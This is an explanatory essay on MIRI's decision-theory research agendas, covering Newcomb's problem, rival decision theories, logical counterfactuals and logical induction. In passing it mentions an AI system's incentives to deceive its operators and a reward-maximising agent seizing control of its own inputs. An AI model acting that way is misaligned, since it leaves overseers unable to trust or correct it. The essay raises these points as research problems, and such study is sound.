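# The missing success criterion for decision theory in MIRI's research agendas

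## What did MIRI ask for when it asked for a theory of good decisions?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and preferences. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, listed it among the open problems of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue goals that serve people. MIRI wanted a procedure that always identifies the best action available to an agent, but there was no agreed test for whether a proposed procedure did that.

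Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such AI with human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years largely on foundational mathematics. The decision theory problem dates from this period. By 2020 its leaders had lost confidence in their research directions, and MIRI now argues in public for stopping AI development until someone has solved alignment.

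### Two agendas

The problem comes from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a technical report by MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014). It was originally titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", and MIRI renamed it in 2016. The report divides alignment into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making sure the agent cooperates when its programmers want to correct their mistakes. It puts decision theory under the first challenge, along with the questions of how an agent should model a world that contains the agent, how it should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out ("logical uncertainty"), and how it can trust a successor smarter than itself. Decision theory takes up less than two pages of the report. A companion report, *Toward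 Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), presents the argument at length.

Decision theory did not carry over to MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). The agenda lists eight problems, none of them in decision theory, chosen on the supposition that advanced AI might grow out of the machine learning of the day. They include how a system could notice that its training data leave a question open, how to limit its side effects, and how to remove its incentives to deceive its operators. The discussion of side effects comes closest to decision theory. It suggests that existing causal counterfactuals might help to separate the intended consequences of reaching a goal from the unintended ones, but it does not call for a better theory of counterfactuals.

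MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the new agenda, includes a chart that matches the new agenda's topics to the old one's. Decision theory, a topic in the old agenda, has no match in the new one. MIRI had not dropped the subject, since it planned to give about half its time to each agenda.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Nearly everyone in the argument accepts expected utility theory. A utility function represents the agent's preferences by giving each possible outcome a number, higher for better. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that act. The agent should take the act with the highest expected utility. For example, a ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $30, so someone whose utility is proportional to money should prefer it to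 a sure $25.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the quantity like this:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here a is an act, the oⱼ are the possible outcomes, x is what the agent has observed, and U is the utility function. The problem is the hooked arrow. P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability of outcome oⱼ in the hypothetical case where the agent does a, but the formula doesn't specify how to construct that case. In everyday choices this hardly matters, because the act is correlated only with things it causes. It matters in Newcomb-like problems, where something the agent can't causally influence depends on, or is correlated with, how the agent decides.

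The original of these is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in box B only if it guessed that the agent would take box B alone. The predictor has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

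| | Predictor expected box B alone | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Four theories matter for what follows, and each amounts to a different way of building the hypothetical case. (Which of them gets Newcomb's problem right is a long dispute of its own.)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks what would probably be true given the news that it had done a, and picks the act that would be the best news. Taking only box B would be excellent news about its contents, so the agent does that. Critics object that an act can be good news without producing good results. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. On learning that she took the $1, one would guess that she had a reason, perhaps a strange man nearby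 who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But taking the $1 without such a reason would leave her $99 poorer than taking the $100.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it would cause. In the method supplied by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, one draws a graph of what causes what, finds the node for the agent's action, cuts every arrow leading into it, sets the node to a, and traces the effects along the remaining arrows. The action does not affect the predictor's guess, so the guess stays fixed, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that CDT is the academic standard.

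Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 on LessWrong, the community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's writings. Instead of choosing the act that looks best now, an agent following UDT chooses the policy, a rule assigning an action to each observation it might make, that looks best from its prior, before it takes any observation into account. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a blackmailer who can predict an AI system from its source code. The blackmailer has a virus that will cost both parties at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million, and will release it only when confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so an agent following CDT pays. An agent that compares whole policies refuses, because nobody would release the virus against a system that refuses. UDT also treats the choice as the output of an algorithm. When the agent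 supposes a different choice, it supposes that every process running or accurately predicting the same algorithm also gives a different result. It therefore takes only box B in Newcomb's problem.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later theory in the same family, from Yudkowsky and Soares. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that compute 6288 + 1048 will both show 7336, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence", and they hold that it links an agent to anyone who predicts the agent by modelling its reasoning. An FDT agent therefore also takes only box B in Newcomb's problem. They prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, as UDT does, though the 2017 paper works with single acts. They also concede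 that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about a function giving an output it does not give, and they call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

### A program that does only one thing

The 2014 agenda was about that gap. The obvious way to find the best action is to work out what would happen if the agent took each available action, then return the one with the highest expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this procedure is incomplete because "would happen" is undefined.

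The difficulty arises when the agent is a deterministic program running in a deterministic environment. It will take exactly one action, but ranking the alternatives requires evaluating the actions it will not take. Each of those evaluations concerns a situation in which a fixed algorithm, given a fixed input, produces something other than what it actually produces. One can appeal vaguely to free will or ignorance when the chooser is human, but a program's source code can be read, and it determines what the program will do on that input.

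Both standard theories run into trouble here. EDT needs the probability of each outcome given the action, which is undefined if the agent certainly will not take the action, because one cannot condition on an event of probability zero. Adding a little randomness does not help much. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. If it does take the best action, it has probably been damaged and should pay a lot to be reset, so EDT undervalues that action because taking it is evidence of damage.

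CDT needs a node in the graph for the agent's action. A sufficiently detailed model of a computer has no such node, only many transistors, so somebody has to decide which of them make up "the action". A coarser model may leave out something that matters. For example, if some actions take more computation than others and the machine can overheat, a graph without the transistors may not capture that effect.

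Soares and Fallenstein put more weight on a different objection to CDT, which concerns copies. Suppose two identical deterministic programs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each must cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent following CDT assigns some probability p to the other program cooperating and holds p fixed while comparing its own moves. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

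The calculation gives weight to cases where one program cooperates and the other defects. Those cases cannot occur, because the same program would have to give two different outputs on the same input. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the hypothetical must change both moves together, and that cooperation is the best action. They report that many decision theorists think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy.

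If one accepts the point about perfect copies, it is hard to say where the link between the programs stops. The other player might run the same algorithm written in a different programming language, match the agent's move only 98% of the time, or lack the algorithm and act on a good but imperfect model of what the agent will do. In each case, something ought to change in the hypothetical where the agent cooperates, but no existing theory specified what.

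### The problems as MIRI posed them

The agenda contains two formal problem statements on decision theory. In "Theory of Counterfactuals", Soares and Fallenstein ask what theory of counterfactual reasoning would let one specify a procedure that always identifies the best action available to a given agent in a given environment, according to a given set of preferences. In "Logical Counterfactuals", they ask what would follow for other algorithms if a given deterministic decision procedure selected an action other than the one it really selects, and whether there is a satisfactory way to formalise such counterfactuals.

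They thought that a general theory of counterfactuals would probably have to cover logical ones, so solving the narrower problem is a likely step towards solving the wider one. Both problems could have been broader. The companion report takes the lists of available actions and possible observations as given, although it acknowledges that identifying either could be hard when the boundary between agent and environment is blurred. In another respect the request is very broad, because it includes situations with other agents, which economists would assign to game theory. Soares and Fallenstein say that the label "decision theory" is secondary.

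That wording relies heavily on the word "best". In the companion report, Soares and Fallenstein themselves argue that maximising expected utility is not enough to determine the best action. It also takes a method of constructing counterfactuals, and different methods lead to different actions for the same preferences. Solving the problem therefore requires a theory of counterfactuals that identifies the best action, but which action is best depends on the theory of counterfactuals. An independent standard for "best" would have to come from elsewhere.

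### Why a safety institute wanted an answer

MIRI's stated motive begins with a distrust of testing. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm found a design that used circuit tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified the signals of nearby computers. It could not have found this design in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A system smarter than its designers would find many more such unforeseen options, and good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of what it would do with them. Its designers would also want to know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why it can be expected to solve it. Decision theory was meant to help specify the problem.

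According to the companion report, real machines can face Newcomb-like problems, because these arise whenever somebody acts on knowledge of how an agent decides. An AI system's own programmers are in this position. If they can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them, it faces a Newcomb-like problem. Soares and Fallenstein also thought that causal reasoning, which they considered faulty, might well be good enough for building a smarter-than-human system. If so, ordinary AI research would give nobody a reason to repair it.

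The companion report argues that a very intelligent system would only partly repair its own reasoning. Suppose an agent that follows CDT knows that somebody is about to copy it and set it against the copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Before the copying, it expects 2 rather than 1 if it rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too, so it rewrites itself. After the copying, each of the two could still rewrite itself but sees no gain in it, because each treats the other's choice as independent of its own. CDT's advice has reversed even though the agent's preferences are the same. Left to improve itself, such an agent would end up with a rule that deals well with Newcomb-like problems that begin after the rewrite and badly with any that began earlier, and anyone who held its original source code could put it into one of the earlier kind. This is a good argument against leaving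 the repair to the system if one already agrees that defecting against a copy is a mistake, but someone who thinks defection is rational will see less to repair.

MIRI's search for a theory of good decisions is commonly misread as an attempt to find the right decision theory and program it into an AI. Soares and Fallenstein write that the process that would pick out the best decision "could not be *run*, of course", and they close by saying that identifying practical algorithms is not directly the goal. One version of UDT that they write out would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. They say this is acceptable because they are defining what it is to choose the best policy.

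MIRI wanted a theory that would do for decisions in general what Claude Shannon had done for computer chess. In 1950 Shannon described an idealised way to play by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but his description showed what practical chess programs approximate, which helped people judge whether a given shortcut was any good. The misreading has some basis, since real systems were still meant to approximate the ideal, and a wrong ideal would have given them the wrong target. The comparison is also a little generous to decision theory, because chess already had an agreed criterion of success in checkmate and decision theory had no equivalent.

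Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the objection that this work was just general AI research. They granted that progress might make intelligent systems easier to build as well as easier to align, but replied that it would help much more with alignment, because without it designers would have to judge their heuristics by intuition. They also accepted that the problem might prove too hard, or that there might be no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals. As a fallback, they considered having an AI system work out which decision theory humans would have wanted, given more time to think, but noted that somebody would first have to trust the system to make that decision well.

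## What would have counted as a solution?

Suppose someone had sent MIRI a theory of counterfactuals in 2015 and claimed that it solved the problem. To check, MIRI would have had to apply the theory to some cases and see whether it picked the best action in each. But the agenda offers no way to know which action is best without already having a theory of counterfactuals.

### The circle in the request

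Any method of constructing counterfactuals (hypothetical cases, one for each available action) gives a procedure for choosing when combined with a utility function. MIRI wanted a method whose procedure always returns the best action. But the best action is defined by preferences and counterfactuals together, a combination that Soares and Fallenstein call an "optimization target". In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, the procedure that uses causal counterfactuals returns "defect" and the one that uses logical counterfactuals returns "cooperate", and each is the best action by that procedure's own target.

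If "best" means best according to the candidate theory, every candidate passes, including a silly one in which raising one's left hand always makes one rich. If it means best according to some other theory of counterfactuals, applying the test requires already having the theory MIRI was looking for. The only other option is a sense of "best" that does not depend on counterfactuals. Actual results cannot supply it, because a deterministic program gets only one result, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

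Soares and Fallenstein had definite views about which actions were best. They describe a version of the blackmail case in which the blackmailer already has the agent's original source code, and the agent then gets a chance to alter itself so that it will never pay. They think it clearly should. An agent following CDT might instead pay $49 million to avoid the alteration, because it treats the blackmailer's model of its original code as independent of anything it does now. If it is sure that the modelled agent would stay unaltered and pay, it expects to be blackmailed either way. By causal counterfactuals, it is then better to spend $149 million on avoiding the alteration and paying the blackmailer than to refuse and lose $150 million. Many readers will agree with Soares and Fallenstein, but their agreement rests on a judgement about the case that a defender of CDT has not accepted as a standard.

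Soares and Fallenstein judge their own favoured theory in the same way. One formal version of UDT searches for mathematical proofs of what each policy would lead to. They test it on a game in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can predict the human perfectly. The human knows this and writes 9, so the agent writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein count this as a case where UDT misidentifies the best policy, because it seems unsatisfactory that better prediction should leave an agent worse off. Yet $1 is the most the agent can get once the human has written 9. Whether it had a better policy depends on what the human would have written if the agent had been disposed to respond differently, which is another question about counterfactuals.

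### Chess and the measure of intelligence

The agenda contains models of what a finished answer would look like. According to Soares and Fallenstein, anyone designing a chess program first needs a predicate for checkmate, meaning an exact condition that a position either meets or does not, and a description of the game as a tree of moves to search. To illustrate what it is like to lack the tree, they cite an 1836 essay by Edgar Allan Poe about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe argued that a machine can do algebra because each step follows necessarily from the last, but cannot play chess because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. He knew what it means to win at chess but lacked the idea of tree search, which Shannon later described.

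The utility function is decision theory's counterpart to checkmate, since it scores outcomes much as the rules of chess score final positions. But the rules of chess also fix the position that results from every legal move, including moves the player will not make. A search can therefore work backwards from the end of the game, marking a position as won if some move from it leaves the opponent in a lost position. The search does not require working out what the world would be like if a player who was certain to move a knight had moved a bishop. An agent that is part of its environment has no such rules, and its utility function can score any outcome it is given but does not determine which outcome to assign to an action the agent will not take.

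The other model is a "universal measure of intelligence" that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Soares and Fallenstein write in a footnote that "This is the type of formalization we are looking for", by which they mean a metric for how well an agent would achieve some set of goals. In simplified notation, the measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ ranges over computable environments, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so simple environments count for more. This scoring rule gives "the most intelligent agent" an exact meaning. Hutter had already described the ideal solution, an idealised agent called AIXI that gets the top score but that no computer could run.

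Soares and Fallenstein did not think the measure was good enough. Reward reaches the agent through its observations, so a top scorer would probably seize control of its own inputs instead of doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. The measure also assumes that agent and environment are separate except for a channel that carries observations and actions. This assumption is unrealistic, but it lets the measure handle counterfactuals. The environment is a program with a slot for the agent's action, so one can put any action in the slot and see what follows. An agent that runs on a computer inside its environment has no such slot, so the method fails. Soares and Fallenstein explicitly ask how to score such an agent in the agenda's problem about world models, but in the decision theory problem they write only "best".

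### A neighbouring problem that got its test

Logical uncertainty, another problem on the 2014 agenda, also started out without a clear success criterion. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, but they admitted that it was not yet clear which properties such a method should or could have. Two years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), by a MIRI team, still said that a major obstacle was the lack of clarity about what would count as a solution, and it then proposed a criterion.

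Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum before calculating anything.

People looking for a better standard had mostly listed properties that a good reasoner should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 of them. For instance, a reasoner that cannot calculate a distant digit of π should assign about a 10% probability to that digit being 7, and about 30% of the claims it rates 30% likely should turn out to be true. The whole list could not serve as a test because some of the properties conflict. No computable method can both be logically consistent in the limit and approach certainty about every universal claim as it sees all the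 instances confirmed.

Garrabrant and colleagues settled on a criterion about betting. The reasoner acts as a market that quotes a price between $0 and $1 for each mathematical sentence every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50%. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow process of deduction produces theorems. Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that the theorems so far leave open. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, which amounts to unbounded profit from bounded risk.

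Suppose the market keeps quoting 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2" and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader could lose everything it has spent. After that, each share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if it can work out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

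Garrabrant and colleagues also require a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise the criterion would be impossible to meet. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Without the continuity requirement, a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, and it would profit whatever the market quoted. With the requirement, a trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between.

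Every term in the criterion has a mathematical definition, so a theorem can settle whether an algorithm meets it, even for someone who thinks the approach is misguided. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their algorithm does. It works through a list of all the efficient traders, caps how much each can lose, and merges them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day it finds prices at which the merged trader can make at most a tiny profit. The merged trader could exploit the market if any trader on the list could, so limiting its profits this way ensures that none of them can.

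The proof does not show whether the criterion captures good reasoning. The main evidence that it does is that Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to have only two of the 17 properties, being computable and being hard to exploit, and ten others followed. This is good evidence because different people had proposed those properties over several decades for different reasons. But Garrabrant and colleagues call the result a "partial solution". The algorithm is too inefficient to be practical and gives no way to decide what is worth thinking about. They also prove that no computable function can bound how long such a reasoner will take to become confident of a given theorem.

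A more important gap for decision theory is in answering questions with impossible premises. For example, a mathematician can say what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. One of the 17 properties is the ability to answer such questions sensibly. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that some decision-making algorithms need this ability, because they evaluate what would happen if they gave an output that they do not give. They describe their own algorithm's performance here as "interesting but unclear". So the criterion for logical uncertainty did not provide one for logical counterfactuals. Logical induction also fits awkwardly with UDT. A UDT agent chooses its policy using a prior that already contains everything it might learn, but a logical inductor's early beliefs are too uninformed to be a good basis for that choice.

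### A criterion for choice

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) states a criterion for decisions too. It considers an agent that faces a long series of decision problems. Each time, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. To count as rational, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. It must also test rival hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent has to keep trying its recommendations, and it may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these trials fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

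The criterion works without counterfactuals because the theory defines rewards only for the options that the agent takes. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between a sure 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every consequence of its own code would be stuck, because whichever option it knew it would take, the other would look better. An agent that meets the criterion learns to take the sure 0.5 and to expect 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computing power can meet the criterion.

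This criterion is a real test, but it doesn't address MIRI's question, which was how to find the best action in any single situation. It applies only to repeated decisions and only in the limit, and the agent considers only the immediate reward and ignores effects on later problems. It also doesn't settle the disputed cases. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when such agents play against each other, they can settle into any pattern of play that is good enough for each of them compared with what it could guarantee alone. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, that includes cooperating every time and cooperating only occasionally.

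### The reply that the criterion was the goal

MIRI had a strong answer to the complaint that its problem came without a test: finding the test was part of the research, and the main part. Soares and Fallenstein write, "A well-posed question often frames its answer", and they thought that a formal account of how to identify the best policy would fully characterise ideal decision-making. If they were right, critics who wanted an agreed criterion in 2014 were asking for the result before the research had been done. The work on logical uncertainty supports them, since Garrabrant and colleagues published their criterion and an algorithm that meets it in the same paper.

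MIRI later gave a broader version of this defence. It took the strange advice that CDT and EDT give about copies and predictors as a sign that people do not yet understand what good decision-making is. Someone who knew no probability theory could use trial and error to build a machine that handles probabilities, as evolution did with humans, but they would struggle to tell in advance which designs were promising or to trace a fault to its cause. On this view, the lack of a criterion at the start is no objection to the research, because it is part of the ignorance that the research was supposed to remove.

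This reply is right about timing, but it does not explain how researchers would know they had found the right criterion. People working on logical uncertainty could draw on properties that were hard to dispute. For example, nobody argues for giving a 90% probability to an unknown digit of π being a 7. Where the properties conflicted, a theorem showed that no computable method could have them all, which was a reason to give one up. Decision theorists, however, disagree about basic cases. If a criterion implied cooperating with a perfect copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma, MIRI would see that as a success, while those who think defection is rational would see it as a mistake.

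The reply also fits poorly with how MIRI selected its problems. Soares and Fallenstein say they chose ones that are "concrete and admit immediate progress", though they concede that it is less clear whether anyone can fully solve them. The central problem does not fit this description, although some of the work does, such as a proof that certain programs will cooperate with each other in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without being exploitable.

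Without a criterion, failure was also hard to recognise. Soares and Fallenstein allowed that there might be no satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals, but nobody could prove this without first saying what "satisfactory" means. Garrabrant and colleagues could cite proofs that certain properties are incompatible because those properties had been stated exactly. Soares and Fallenstein also said it was not clear whether their questions about logical counterfactuals are meaningful, and without a criterion it is difficult to distinguish a meaningless question from a very hard one. Giving up and using CDT would not have ended the work either, because someone would still have to specify what counts as an action or an observation.

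One can value the research without expecting a final answer. Any formal definition of a flaw in a decision procedure might be flawed, so researchers can search for flaws but may never be able to certify that none remain. They might still learn how AI systems could decide badly, or make progress on related puzzles such as free will. They can also detect progress in a weaker way, by requiring a decision theory to deal with many puzzles at once. This requirement rules out many candidates, but it does not show when the problem is solved.

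Some AI safety researchers doubted that an ideal decision theory exists, and they called the assumption that one does "realism about rationality". They compared momentum, which has an exact equation, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is just as indispensable in biology, but nobody can write a simple formula for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. If good decision-making is more like fitness, the criterion MIRI wanted may not exist.

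This objection applies less to decision theory as a whole than to MIRI's request. Biologists prove exact results about how traits spread through a population without a general formula for fitness, and decision theorists might learn a lot about particular kinds of problem in the same way. But MIRI wanted a procedure that always identifies the best action, and the example of fitness gives no reason to expect one. Logical induction is some evidence against the sceptics, because it provided an exact criterion for reasoning about unproved mathematics, which could also have seemed too messy for one. The evidence is limited, since the criterion covers only part of good reasoning and its guarantees mostly concern the long run.

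### Where a test might come from

*Agent foundations* (Alex Altair, 2025) contrasts the usual standards of science and mathematics, and its subtitle describes the field that includes this work as "not really math, not really science". A scientific theory gains support by correctly predicting new observations, while a theorem only has to follow from its axioms, whether or not they describe anything real. Neither standard is enough for decision theory. No observation shows that an action was rational, and a theorem about UDT can establish what UDT recommends but not whether the recommendation is right.

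To break the circle, a test would have to help identify the best action without assuming the theory of counterfactuals being tested. One could compare a theory's verdicts with people's judgements about cases like Newcomb's problem, measure how much utility agents get by following it, or check whether they would choose to keep following it. One could also look for an independent account of what makes a logical counterfactual correct and reject any theory that conflicts with it. A more modest approach is to name a specific mistake that any acceptable theory must avoid. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that reasons by proof takes $5 when it could have taken $10.

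## Do Newcomb-like problems have agreed answers to test a theory against?

The most familiar way to test a decision theory is to describe a case, decide which action is right, and check whether the theory recommends it. This would break the circle in MIRI's request if people could recognise the best action in a case without first settling how to construct counterfactuals. But the test needs cases whose answers the rival parties accept, and they have never agreed on the answer to Newcomb's problem.

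### Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. The prizes are as before: $1,000 in box A, and either $1,000,000 or nothing in box B. EDT conditions on the choice. If the agent takes only box B, the million is there with probability p. If it takes both boxes, the million is there only if the predictor made a mistake, which has probability 1 − p. The expected payoffs are:

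Box B alone: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking one box is better when p is greater than 0.5005. At 99% accuracy, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average, against $11,000 for taking both. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If box A held $500,000, the threshold would be 0.75.

A predictor's good track record is not enough to make EDT recommend taking only box B. If 99% of people take only box B, someone who always predicts that choice will be right 99% of the time, but the million will be there whatever the agent does, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT recommends taking only box B only if the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given that choice than given taking both.

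CDT calculates the values differently because the predictor has already acted, so the agent can no longer affect the probability q that the million is in box B. Taking box B alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. CDT therefore recommends taking both, even if the predictor has never been wrong. This is known as the dominance argument. One act dominates another if it does better in some states of the world and worse in none.

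Dominance arguments are safe only when the state of the world doesn't depend on the act. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail her exam, and that in either case she would rather have spent the evening at the cinema. The argument fails because studying affects whether she passes. Everyone accepts this restriction, but people disagree about which kind of dependence matters. The contents of box B depend on the choice probabilistically but not causally, so the dominance argument for taking both boxes works only if causal dependence is the kind that matters. Defenders of EDT therefore think that the argument assumes its conclusion.

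Yudkowsky and Soares make this complaint more generally. In their view, every method of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral way to choose between methods. FDT's method holds fixed the link between the agent's decision and the prediction, so switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. They compare CDT's method to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

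The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the comparison. He refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He replies that when defenders of CDT ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they imagine an agent whose decision function also says to take one box. They hold the prediction fixed, which is possible because a fallible predictor can be wrong.

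Defenders of CDT have a matching complaint about EDT's calculation. They can agree that people who take one box receive $990,000 on average, but they deny that this figure measures what the agent can bring about. Her choice is evidence about what the predictor did earlier. They think that an agent who chooses on the basis of the $990,000 treats evidence of a million dollars as a way of getting it. Neither side has made an arithmetic mistake, but each thinks the other has calculated the wrong quantity.

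### From Nozick to Ahmed

Nozick presented Newcomb's problem in 1969 as a conflict between two principles that both seem sound, maximising expected utility and never choosing a dominated act. Philosophers then looked for other cases that might show which principle should take priority. The best known is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms (1980).

In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal cancer, compared with 1% for everyone else. The agent doesn't know whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

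Under CDT, she should smoke, because smoking gains her $1,000 and can't affect her health. Under EDT, she should refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Many philosophers think EDT is plainly mistaken here. But the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of taking both boxes and survival in place of the million. Allan Gibbard and William Harper used this kind of parallel in 1978 to argue, as Yudkowsky and Soares report it, that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain.

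FDT combines the answers that Gibbard and Harper thought incompatible: it takes one box and smokes. It treats the cases differently because Newcomb's predictor models the agent's reasoning, whereas a lesion doesn't. When an FDT agent supposes that her decision function gives a different output, she supposes that the prediction changes too, but not her risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT itself treats the cases differently if the agent can bind herself in advance. A CDT agent would commit herself to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction, but she would see no benefit in committing herself not to smoke, however early the offer came. This is a good reason to think that the answers to the two problems need not go together, though it doesn't show that taking one box is right once the prediction has been made.

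Defenders of EDT have questioned whether it recommends refraining from smoking. Ellery Eells argued in 1984 that the lesion can influence the choice only through the agent's desires. If she notices a craving for cigarettes, she already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence, so EDT permits it. This argument is known as the "tickle defence", after the feeling that reveals the lesion. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it also leads EDT to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a defender who uses it must give up the one-box answer.

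Yudkowsky and Soares think EDT is wrong, but they call the smoking lesion, one of the standard counterexamples to it, "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. The agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. If she lives among people who follow EDT, none of them smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. For the correlation to hold, she must live among people who decide differently from her and not know that they do.

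In 1981 David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that it picks acts for what they would reveal rather than what they would do. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, has answered with cases meant to show that CDT gives bad advice. In one, called Dicing with Death, Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will visit and is waiting there. For a small fee, the agent can let an unpredictable coin decide, which gives an even chance of escape. CDT never recommends paying, because however the agent divides its confidence between the cities, at least one seems to offer an even chance or better for free. Ahmed thinks this advice is clearly wrong, but Schwarz does not accept that CDT makes a mistake here.

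Ahmed is as confident in one-boxing on the original problem as Lewis was in two-boxing. *Newcomb University* quotes his claim, from a 2018 work, that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as fire will burn.

### Twins, a driver and a blackmailer

The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, which Soares and Fallenstein used against CDT, is also a form of Newcomb's problem, as Lewis showed in 1979. The copy's cooperation corresponds to the million in box B, and the player's defection corresponds to taking the extra thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares make the match exact by using Newcomb's dollar amounts as payoffs.

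With the smaller payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, otherwise 3 for the defector and 0 for the other), the link between the players has to be stronger to favor cooperation. Suppose the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability r. Conditional on the agent's move, the expected payoff is 2r for cooperating and 3 − 2r for defecting, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if r is above 0.75. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who matches the agent 90% of the time, when cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2. A CDT agent defects at any r. They cite Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and James Joyce as defenders of defecting, and Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit as early critics of it.

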